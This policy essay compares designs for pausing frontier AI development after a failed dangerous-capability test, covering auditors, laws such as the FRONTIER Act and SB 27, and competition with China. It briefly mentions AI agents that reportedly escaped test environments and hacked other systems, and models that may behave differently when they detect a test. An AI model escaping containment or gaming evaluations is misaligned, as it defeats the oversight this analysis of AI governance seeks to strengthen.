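| 31 December 2026 | To announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | To have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | To aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance |

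The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing anything. Oddly, each company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any minimum standards for the auditor to check, and the company sets those standards itself.

The accord resembles the 2023 paper's version with several auditors, since each company hires its own. But it leaves out the requirement that would make a pause coordinated, because a bad audit at one company doesn't oblige the other five to do anything. It does get more companies used to having outsiders inspect their work. Anthropic and OpenAI had already brought in evaluators by the time the companies set the deadlines, so the promise to hire an auditor may change more at the other four.

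The standards body that Hassabis proposed in July comes closer to a single shared auditor. It would test every participant's models, so developers couldn't choose a more lenient examiner. It would also depend less on any one company because the whole industry would fund it. But it would test models before release, which could be too late for a danger that appears during training or internal use. The version that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning also lacks the federal oversight in Hassabis's proposal. Unless the three companies give up control of its budget and appointments, it will depend on the companies whose models it may have to fail.

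To serve as the auditor in a coordinated pause, the body would need the right to test models during training, the duty to tell every member when a model fails, and the power to decide when work resumes. None of these appears in the public accounts of the plan.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet it directly pays its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture is to attack Anthropic's newest models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards.

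Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that the money should come from a shared fund or from government, and said it was paying because neither source existed yet. That is a reasonable excuse for starting, but the conflict of interest remains. AI evaluators have no equivalent of the US rule that prohibits most kinds of joint business between an accounting firm and the listed companies it audits. That rule exists because a firm with a valuable relationship to protect may not want to report bad news.

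METR has different ties. It raises its money from donors and has said in the past that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models. But Gyges quotes METR acknowledging that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such close friends at a client might have to withdraw from the audit. In a field this small, a similarly strict rule could exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. METR has disagreed publicly with Anthropic, so its ties don't always prevent it from speaking out, but it hasn't yet faced a case in which its opinion would cost a friend's company half a billion dollars.

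### The trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from Gujarat, a state in western India where factories with a high potential for pollution have to submit an independent environmental audit every year. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan report a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that changed this arrangement for some factories and not others.

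The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under new rules and left the rest with the old ones. Under the new rules:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random
- the auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, whatever the result
- independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements
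- in the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke. When engineers measured the same chimneys, they found that 59% broke it. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors were making up numbers rather than measuring badly.

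Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Auditors who worked in both groups also reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The factories also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how much the factories' readings typically vary). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

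The experiment gives good reason to stop letting AI developers choose and pay their own auditors. A common pool would be affordable. A 0.1% levy on A's $40 billion revenue would raise $40 million a year, more than half of what METR recently raised in six months. A second evaluator could repeat a random sample of tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat. Random assignment would be harder, because only a handful of evaluators are qualified and a team needs time to learn how a company's systems work. A single shared auditor would remove the need for assignment, but the developers would have to let somebody else control its budget and appoint its leaders. Otherwise, they would still collectively be choosing and paying their own examiner.

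The trial introduced its first three changes together, so it can't show which change mattered most. If the repeat measurements produced most of the effect, a pool without them would achieve much less.

A more basic difference is that dangerous capabilities are harder to measure than the dust from a chimney. A second engineer can check the first one's dust reading, but nobody has an equally reliable test for dangerous capabilities, let alone for whether a model would misuse them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could verify. She proposes making the evidence itself more public so that outsiders can help develop the standards. Better pay can make an auditor report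 what it knows, but it may still not know whether A's model is dangerous, particularly if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

In Gujarat, the audits also went to a regulator that could close a factory or have its water and electricity cut off, so an honest report could lead to a serious penalty. A shared auditor for AI developers would have only its contracts and the threat of publicity.

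## Pausing required by law

The auditors in Gujarat reported to a regulator that could close factories. Alaga and Schuett's fourth design, the legal mandate, would put similar enforcement power behind AI evaluations.

### From a failed test to permission to resume

Under a legal mandate, Developer A must hire an outside auditor. When A's model takes over the simulated network, the auditor reports the result to the regulator within a fixed time, perhaps 72 hours. The regulator orders A to stop training the model and to stop using it internally. It sends similar orders to Developer B, whose half-trained model may have the same ability, and to Developer C, which has made no promises and signed no agreement. A mandate is the only one of the four designs that applies to C without its consent, provided C operates where the regulator has authority.

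The order to B is the hardest to justify, because B has broken no rule and its model has failed no test. Aviation offers a partial precedent, since the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can restrict every aircraft of a given design if it finds a dangerous fault in one and thinks the others are likely to develop it. In March 2019, after two crashes abroad, it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, including planes that had flown without trouble, and the ban lasted 20 months. But those planes shared a design, and the FAA didn't ground Airbus's jets, whereas a coordinated pause would stop a competitor's product because it is probably similar to the one that prompted the pause.

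A short order would be fairer to B. The regulator could stop B's training run for 14 days while the auditor tests the latest checkpoint, and the order would lapse unless the tests found signs of the dangerous ability. A's pause would last until the auditor had investigated the failure and the regulator accepted that the model met the safety threshold. A could appeal to a court, but the pause would have to stay in force during the appeal, because otherwise A could finish training before the judges ruled.

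The fines would have to be large. In the earlier example, A earns $40 billion a year and would gain $3 billion by working through a three-month pause. Cancelling that gain would take a daily fine of about $33 million if the regulator were certain to catch A, and about $67 million if the chance of catching it were 50%. A statute can also make violations punishable by prison for executives, which a contract can't do.

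### Licensed private regulators

In one variant, the government licenses private companies to do most of the regulating. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed this for AI in 2019 and called it a regulatory market. The government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk of a catastrophic cyberattack. Licensed companies compete to write tests and rules to achieve it, and every developer has to hire one of them. If A's private regulator stopped A's model, the government could require it, as a condition of its licence, to alert B's private regulator, which would then stop B. The government checks the private regulators' work and revokes the licences of lax ones.

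Private companies can pay AI researchers more than a government agency can, and they can change a test in weeks. But developers could again look for a lenient examiner, and because catastrophes are rare, the government would find it hard to tell which examiners were lenient. Even if a lenient examiner's clients had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would be about a 90% chance of ten years without one. The government would therefore have to repeat some of the tests itself, which requires much of the expertise it had hoped to get from private companies.

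### What existing laws can stop

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a mandate among the laws in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must evaluate such a model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to test these models itself and to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For A, 3% would be $1.2 billion, less than half of what it would gain by ignoring a three-month pause.

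These powers work best against models that people in the EU can already use. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission might be unable to stop A's unreleased model or B's unfinished run. If B were already selling a similar model, the Commission could investigate that too, but it would need evidence about B's model, not just A's failed test.

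Three American states have passed laws for frontier developers, but none of the laws lets an official order a pause. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. Critical incidents include events such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control, but a failed evaluation wouldn't normally count. Fines reach $1 million per violation, which A earns in about 13 minutes. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds an annual independent audit from 2028.

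Legislators considered stronger rules that did not become law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI bills by the think tank CSIS, notes that California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York revived the requirement. A requirement for outside evaluations was also dropped from SB 53 and the RAISE Act before they became law. CSIS observes that the bills that passed mostly ask developers to do what the industry already does. Such laws are unlikely to make a company stop when stopping is expensive.

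Illinois kept its audit requirement, but Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects auditors to compete for clients by causing them the least trouble. The developer pays the auditor, and the law requires only "generally accepted auditing standards", which barely exist for frontier AI. The law also gives no state agency explicit power to write more detailed standards.

### Proposals in Congress and California

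In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year and have it license the companies that audit frontier developers. Bullock calls it the best federal plan so far but points out that it leaves unclear what happens if an auditor finds a developer's safeguards inadequate. The draft would also suspend, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper says this could include all three state laws.

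Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and added a power to stop a model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary would need a new finding to renew it. A developer that ignored an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful breach would be a crime. Over 90 days the fines could reach $900 million, so prosecution would probably deter A more than the fines would.

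The bill would cover A's unreleased model, but A could argue that the risk isn't "imminent" because the model is on an isolated computer cluster and isn't about to attack anyone. A catastrophic risk means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A's failed evaluation is stronger evidence of what the model can do than of what will happen soon. B has an even better defence, because the secretary would need a separate finding about its half-trained model. The FRONTIER Act would therefore allow emergency pauses for only one model at a time. Congress could make it coordinate pauses by letting a confirmed failure trigger a short pause order to every developer with a similar model.

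The bill also partly adopts the idea of licensed private regulators. FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* explains that an ordinary auditor would check whether a large developer complies with its chosen safety framework. The largest developers, about five companies, would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether their safety practices are good enough. That organisation would have to refer an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, but it couldn't order a pause itself.

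A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Developers would have to build the technical means to comply. If the final text doesn't require the danger to be imminent, officials might find the act easier to use against B.

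Amodei's November essay goes further than either bill. According to Parekh's summary in *AI* (2026), companies near the frontier would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a model or using it internally. The government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training. Above certain capability thresholds, a developer couldn't train or deploy a model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

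The outline also includes a wait before a developer may use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted 14 for itself. Suppose B finishes a new model every 120 days. Under the legal wait, each model could help build its successor for only the last 30 to 60 of those days. B would have to wait even if nobody had shown its model to be dangerous, but A's failed test wouldn't lengthen the wait. B might avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last.

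California's SB 27, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December 2026, would deal with that loophole by restarting the waiting period whenever a model's weights change. It would also limit the share of computing power that a very large developer may spend on frontier research (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Analyzing SB 27*, 2026). Both limits would start on 1 April 2027, but the bill leaves the length of the waiting period and the size of the share blank. From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could limit the pace of AI progress in other ways. Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsoring organisations, think SB 27 might gain a year "quite optimistically".

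| Law or proposal | Disclosure | Outside audit | Power to block a model | Could A's failed test stop B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Yes | Not required, but the Commission can test | Yes, mainly once it is on the market | Only with evidence about B's model |
| SB 53, California (in force) | Yes | No | No | No |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Yes | No | No | No |
| SB 315, Illinois (from January 2027) | Yes | Yearly from 2028 | No | No |
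| Great American AI Act (draft) | Yes | Yes, by licensed auditors | No clear power | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes | Yes | Yes, including development and internal use | Only with a finding about B's model |
| Amodei's outline | Yes | Yes, with embedded evaluators | Yes, including training | Not automatically, but B faces the same wait and thresholds |
| SB 27, California (bill) | Yes | Checks on reports from October 2028 | The state could limit the pace of progress | Possibly, and its limits slow B anyway |

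### How governments have acted without such a law

No law in the table makes A's failed test a sufficient reason to stop B, but in the summer of 2026 the US government extended its restrictions from Anthropic's models to OpenAI's. On 12 June, it first used export controls to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether.

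The episode shows how quickly a government can act, but it is a poor model for a mandate. Bullock says the government was caught by surprise, relied on powers not designed for AI and gave Anthropic no due process. A developer can't work out how to pass a test without knowing which test its model failed.

In *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, Constantin (2026) relays a Politico report that AI executives who had supported President Trump's deregulation considered the improvised crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed. Earlier that month, Trump had signed an order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day government review. Obernolte and Trahan stress that the review was voluntary in their Bloomberg Government article, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

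States can also sue after something goes wrong. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, which the state called a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Such a lawsuit can take years, too long to stop a training run. But the risk of paying damages makes continuing after a failed test less attractive, particularly if the test result would later be evidence in court. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect a company from such claims.

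Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If the Commission goes ahead, the cases may establish whether it can act on what a developer does before releasing a model.

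### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term describes an industry gaining control over the rules meant to restrain it. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also raises the possibility that the leading companies want rules to protect their position and block newcomers. Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reports that Sacks had also asked in September why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down.

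A company can slow down alone, as Anthropic has done, but this doesn't refute the case for a law, because in the prisoner's dilemma a developer that stops alone gets the worst outcome. A developer could want a rule that binds its competitors out of greed or out of a sincere wish to stop, so it is more useful to look at whom a particular rule would hurt.

SB 27 applies to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year, so it wouldn't burden a small start-up. It could still protect the leaders from a large challenger. If the bill capped research at 20% of computing power, a leader with a million chips could use 200,000 of them for research, while a challenger with 200,000 could use only 40,000. A cap on the absolute amount of computing would treat them more equally.

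Some critics think the danger of capture lies in having no rules. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the campaign group Revolving Door Project, accuses Sacks, a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments, of steering policy to benefit the industry. Sacks's investments give him an interest in the outcome, as Amodei's shares do, but that doesn't make Sacks's argument wrong.

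The dispute over Anthropic's own draft bill further supports the charge. Politico obtained the confidential draft in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators, and the bill would override some state laws.

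Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous models even harder to stop. The criticism is mostly fair, although the FRONTIER Act also requires an imminent risk and sets about the same threshold for harm. The bigger difference is that the FRONTIER Act also covers development and internal use. Under Anthropic's draft, the government apparently couldn't have stopped B's training run.

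Anthropic promised to revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal lobbying, said the text didn't include everything the company wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were so new (quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz, 2026). *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Amodei said in December that he hadn't read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its task. Yet in October a company spokesperson had called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". In his November outline, Amodei asked for much stronger powers than the draft contained, so what Anthropic now gives legislators will be better evidence of its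 intentions than either text.

### Slow laws, old definitions and weak regulators

Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, warns that AI could advance from a toy to something like a country of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to act. The EU's experience supports this concern. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and couldn't enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. In the US, Obernolte and Trahan turned their draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act, in only seven weeks, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed it as pending in committee in September. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

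Democrats will then control both chambers. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that their leaders want an AI safety law but may face resistance from the White House. If Trump vetoed a bill, its supporters would need two thirds of each chamber to override him. Congress can't write a new statute each time a model fails, so the best way to limit the delay is to pass one general law in advance and let a regulator change the tests and thresholds.

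That would also help when definitions go out of date. The FRONTIER Act covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier bill with the same threshold. LawAI, a research institute, warns that more efficient algorithms may make such thresholds obsolete.

SB 27 may have this problem from the start because it exempts models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Lifland and colleagues think a new model below that limit could already outperform the older, larger models that developers could use after waiting several months. A developer could then use the small model for research and avoid most of the slowdown. They recommend removing or revising the exemption. The EU Act is more flexible, since the Commission can designate a model below the usual limit as a systemic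 risk.

A regulator also needs staff who understand the tests. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticises how little the bill does to set up the office that would run the scheme. The bill provides no money for the office and no fixed term for its head. It also gives the office no power to demand documents, so officials would depend heavily on what developers and auditors chose to tell them. SB 27 has a similar weakness, with no independent check of developers' computing reports until 18 months after the limit takes effect.

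Congress could fix much of this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget, roughly $1 billion a year, from the companies it regulates, and it keeps inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. AI developers could pay a similar compulsory fee, which would make it harder for any of them to threaten the regulator's funding. Hiring would still be difficult, because the people best able to examine A's model could earn far more working for A.

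### If officials refuse to use their powers

A regulator with money and expertise may still decide not to act. Bullock notes that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, whose department would run the federal scheme, has generally been sceptical about AI safety. Sacks told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" and that safety was up to developers (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Karpf argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervision works only because serious government penalties support it. A mandate also works only with serious penalties, and A will notice if officials never impose them.

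Under a 1985 Supreme Court decision, *Heckler v. Chaney*, judges presume that they can't review a federal agency's refusal to enforce a law. If a statute says that the secretary "may" suspend a dangerous model, nobody can easily force the secretary to do so. A statute that says the secretary "must" issue a short suspension order once two evaluators confirm a failure would reduce the influence of politics. But it would also make it harder for officials to ignore a faulty test, so they would need a quick way to cancel the order.

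State regulators could act when federal ones don't, if federal law lets them. Lotz quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling". The draft Great American AI Act would probably override California's SB 27, which regulates development directly. The FRONTIER Act overrides state laws only on transparency, audits and incident reports, so SB 27's limits on research might survive. But California would then have to enforce them without some of the reports it needs to check compliance.

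### The funding pause on dangerous virus research

The US government has imposed a pause on dangerous research before. On 17 October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled samples of anthrax and bird flu, the White House stopped new funding for certain gain-of-function experiments. The pause covered experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading through the air between mammals. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), later said it had stopped 21 projects. Unlike the flu researchers' pause of 2012, this one didn't depend on scientists agreeing to it.

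The government needed no new law because it was funding the work. It doesn't have that leverage over frontier developers. The NIH also later exempted 10 of the 21 projects from the pause. Some of the stopped work was meant to help develop vaccines and treatments, and a regulator that paused AI research would face similar requests for exemptions from developers working on cyber defence.

The hardest cases were near the edge of the definition. In 2016, NIH officials asked EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit, whether the pause covered experiments it planned with bat coronaviruses at a laboratory in Wuhan, China. EcoHealth argued that it didn't, and the NIH agreed, on condition that the researchers stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021, the NIH said EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that one altered virus had made mice sicker, which EcoHealth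 disputed. The NIH also said the viruses in these experiments were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have become it. Like EcoHealth, B would know more about its own work than the regulator did and would have reason to argue that the pause didn't apply. An auditor that tested B's model could check that argument.

The pause lasted just over three years, until 19 December 2017, when the government introduced a procedure for reviewing risky projects one at a time. Nobody had set a safety threshold in 2014 for laboratories to work towards, so they had to wait for officials to finish writing the rules. An AI developer would find an open-ended pause much harder to accept than one with a published test for restarting.

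The government asked laboratories with private or foreign funding to stop voluntarily, but they could carry on because it had no funding to withhold from them. A statute could cover private work in the United States, but it couldn't by itself stop a laboratory abroad.

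## Developers who do not take part

If Developer C is abroad, or is someone running a downloaded model, even a legal mandate may not reach it. A and B then have to decide whether to stop, knowing that C will carry on.

### What a non-participant gains

While A and B pause, C's next model gets closer to theirs and may overtake them. Some of A's customers may switch to C. If those who leave for good provide 5% of A's $40 billion annual revenue, C gains $2 billion a year to spend on chips and researchers. A's loss could be smaller, because it can keep selling older models that the pause doesn't cover. Researchers who want to train larger models may also leave for C, although Amodei argues that responsible practices attract the best staff.

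A developer that does not pause may also cause the disaster the pause was meant to prevent. Suppose A, B and C each have an independent 20% chance of causing a disaster with a model like A's. The chance of at least one disaster is 49% if all three continue and 20% if only C does, so a partial pause is well worth having. But if A and B are careful and have a 10% chance each, while C is careless and has a 40% chance, stopping A and B reduces the overall chance only from 51% to 40%. If C then built more powerful models because it had taken the lead, and this raised its own chance above 51%, the pause would have made a disaster more likely.

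### Whom each design can reach

| Design | Domestic rival | Foreign developer | User of a model already released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Pressure from staff, customers and the press | Weaker pressure | No |
| Pausing agreement | Only if it signs | Only if it signs, and courts may struggle to enforce it | No |
| Shared auditor | Only if it hires the auditor | Only if it lets the auditor in | No |
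| Legal mandate | Yes | Only where the law applies to it | Can limit hosting and punish misuse |

Voluntary promises have so far extended further abroad than the other approaches. China's Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments, but a Chinese developer would probably refuse to let an American auditor inspect its training runs, and its government might forbid the inspection.

None of the designs can recall an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and participants' promises not to publish frontier weights don't bind other developers. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts several leading open-weight models roughly two to six months behind at release. If the ability to take over a well-defended network reached open-weight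 models after a similar lag, A and B's pause would give defenders a few months to prepare before anyone could download a model with that ability.

A government could still stop companies from hosting a dangerous open-weight model for others. This would limit access to the largest models, which most people cannot run themselves. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need more than a terabyte of memory even when compressed. But Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. A domestic rival could therefore keep improving another company's dangerous model during a pause, unless the pause also covered this kind of further training.

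### How far behind Chinese developers are

Opponents of a pause worry most about China. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single index, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. In July 2026 the blogger scaling01 used preliminary scores on the same index to estimate that Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind (*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). On 3 December, Raschka used a different index to estimate that Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

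Differences in test scores are harder to interpret than differences in time. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the performance gap had shrunk to around 3%, the lowest on record. Two months later, 祁's commentary on why American models had pulled ahead again, *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026), cited a ranking in which the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65. No Chinese model made the top ten, although a Kimi model had ranked fourth before the ranking's publisher changed its tests in late October, adding harder software and science tasks. 祁 thinks the new tests reveal a real gap that earlier ones missed.

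All these comparisons use models that the public can try. A's model is unreleased, so A's lead over C could be longer than any of them suggests.

### How long a pause can last

Suppose A and B lead C by L months and stop completely. If C advances at r times the leaders' usual pace, it draws level after

T = L/r months.

If C moves as fast as the leaders did, r is 1 and a three-month lead allows a three-month pause. If A and B slow to half speed instead of stopping, the gap closes half as fast and the same lead lasts six months.

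Most published estimates of L measure how long ago the leaders were where C is now. A and B need to know how long C will take to reach today's frontier, which may be longer. scaling01 projected that Moonshot would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview around 23 December 2026, 8.6 months after Anthropic announced it. Moonshot may have matched it sooner. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, scored above Claude Fable 5 on Raschka's index, and scaling01 rates Fable 5 about level with Mythos Preview. If so, and if the American developers had all stopped in April, their lead would have lasted about seven months.

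That assumes Moonshot could have made the same progress without newer American models to learn from. Developers can train a model on a stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. According to The Decoder, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026 of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the United States, including through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. It argues that the gap that matters for pacing is the one that would exist if American developers slowed down.

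A simple model shows how much copying could matter. Suppose C normally keeps pace with the leaders, makes a share h of its progress by itself and gets the rest by copying. Once the leaders stop, copying helps C less and less, because there is less left to copy. If its contribution shrinks in proportion to the remaining gap, C draws level after

T = L × ln(1/h)/(1 − h) months.

If C loses all access to the leaders' models, only its own progress remains, and T = L/h. The table assumes that h is one half whenever C copies.

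| Lead at the start | C never relied on copying | C goes on copying during the pause | C relied on copying but loses access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Raschka, December 2026) | 3 months | 4.2 months | 6 months |
| 5 months (scaling01, July 2026) | 5 months | 6.9 months | 10 months |
| 7 months (Epoch AI, average from 2023) | 7 months | 9.7 months | 14 months |

Copying also affects the lead after the pause. If C doesn't copy, a two-month pause cuts a three-month lead to one month, and it stays at one month when everyone returns to their usual speed. If half of C's progress comes from copying, the same pause cuts the lead to 1.3 months, but it recovers to 2.4 months within half a year because C again depends partly on what the leaders do next.

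Nobody knows the value of h. Reuters reported in November that one US official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Copying can also destroy a lead, because if spies steal the weights of A's model, C catches up that day, whatever pause length the formula gives.

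### Whether a pause hands over the lead

Amodei worries that authoritarian states could get ahead during a pause, and Axios reports that American labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would cede the frontier to China. This fear is more serious than it was in 2023 because AI now speeds up AI research. A developer that gets ahead can use its better model to move further ahead, so a developer that loses three months today might later be much more than three months behind.

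Alaga and Schuett called the worry about China "overblown" in 2023 and gave three reasons. They expected pauses to be too short for China to catch up meaningfully, thought export controls on chips would hold Chinese companies back, and thought fear of the Communist Party gave those companies less incentive to build frontier models. The last reason is much weaker now that Moonshot and other Chinese companies publish models a few months behind the world's best.

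The argument about chips has held up better. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, and that the gap in computing power would be even larger. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that export controls and limited capital were holding back Chinese labs, especially start-ups.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses this advantage, which he puts at nine to one in computing power, to make the most detailed case for slowing down. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart and could do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could therefore give up some of its lead and regain it. If A fell level with C and then worked 1.9 times as fast, it would regain a three-month lead in a little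 over three months.

That estimate calls for some caution, because if American labs had been working nearly twice as fast all along, their lead should have grown steadily, and it hasn't. Other labs may have kept pace by copying them, or following may be easier than leading. Parrack's argument is also about labs that slow down but keep working, and extra chips don't help a developer with a training run it has stopped.

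His other arguments also apply to a pause. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a planned stop that prevented such setbacks might add little delay overall. Parrack also thinks frontier labs are not on track to protect themselves against spies working for a state. A lead that China could steal is a weak reason to keep going, and a pause would give the labs time to improve their security.

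Which side is right depends largely on how long the pause lasts. A 14-day stop while an auditor tests B's model would use up about 15% of a 93-day lead. A three-month stop could use up all of it, and so could several short ones in a year if the lead didn't recover in between. The leaders can therefore stay ahead through the brief pauses that a failed evaluation might require, but probably not through an open-ended one unless China's developers slow down too.

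A and B have less room to pause when their rival, C, is domestic. C can buy the same chips and hire from the same pool of researchers, and American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. Of the four designs, only a legal mandate removes this problem.

### Waiting until enough developers join

A developer agreement could include a minimum-participation clause, so that it takes effect only once enough developers have signed. A developer could then sign without guessing whether others will follow, because it has no obligations until enough of them do. It would still have to trust the others to comply afterwards.

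It is hard to choose how much participation a pause agreement should require before it takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can't enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and several of them, including the United States and China, never have. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer needed only 11 ratifications, from countries that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals. It took effect in January 1989, less than 16 months after countries adopted it.

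An AI agreement could copy the Montreal rule by taking effect only once developers with, say, 80% of the computing power used for frontier training had signed. One small developer then couldn't block the agreement, though a careless one might be left out. If every developer had to sign, C could demand special terms or prevent the agreement from taking effect. A high threshold also makes the antitrust problem worse for an agreement among private companies, because the agreement would cover most of the market as soon as it took effect.

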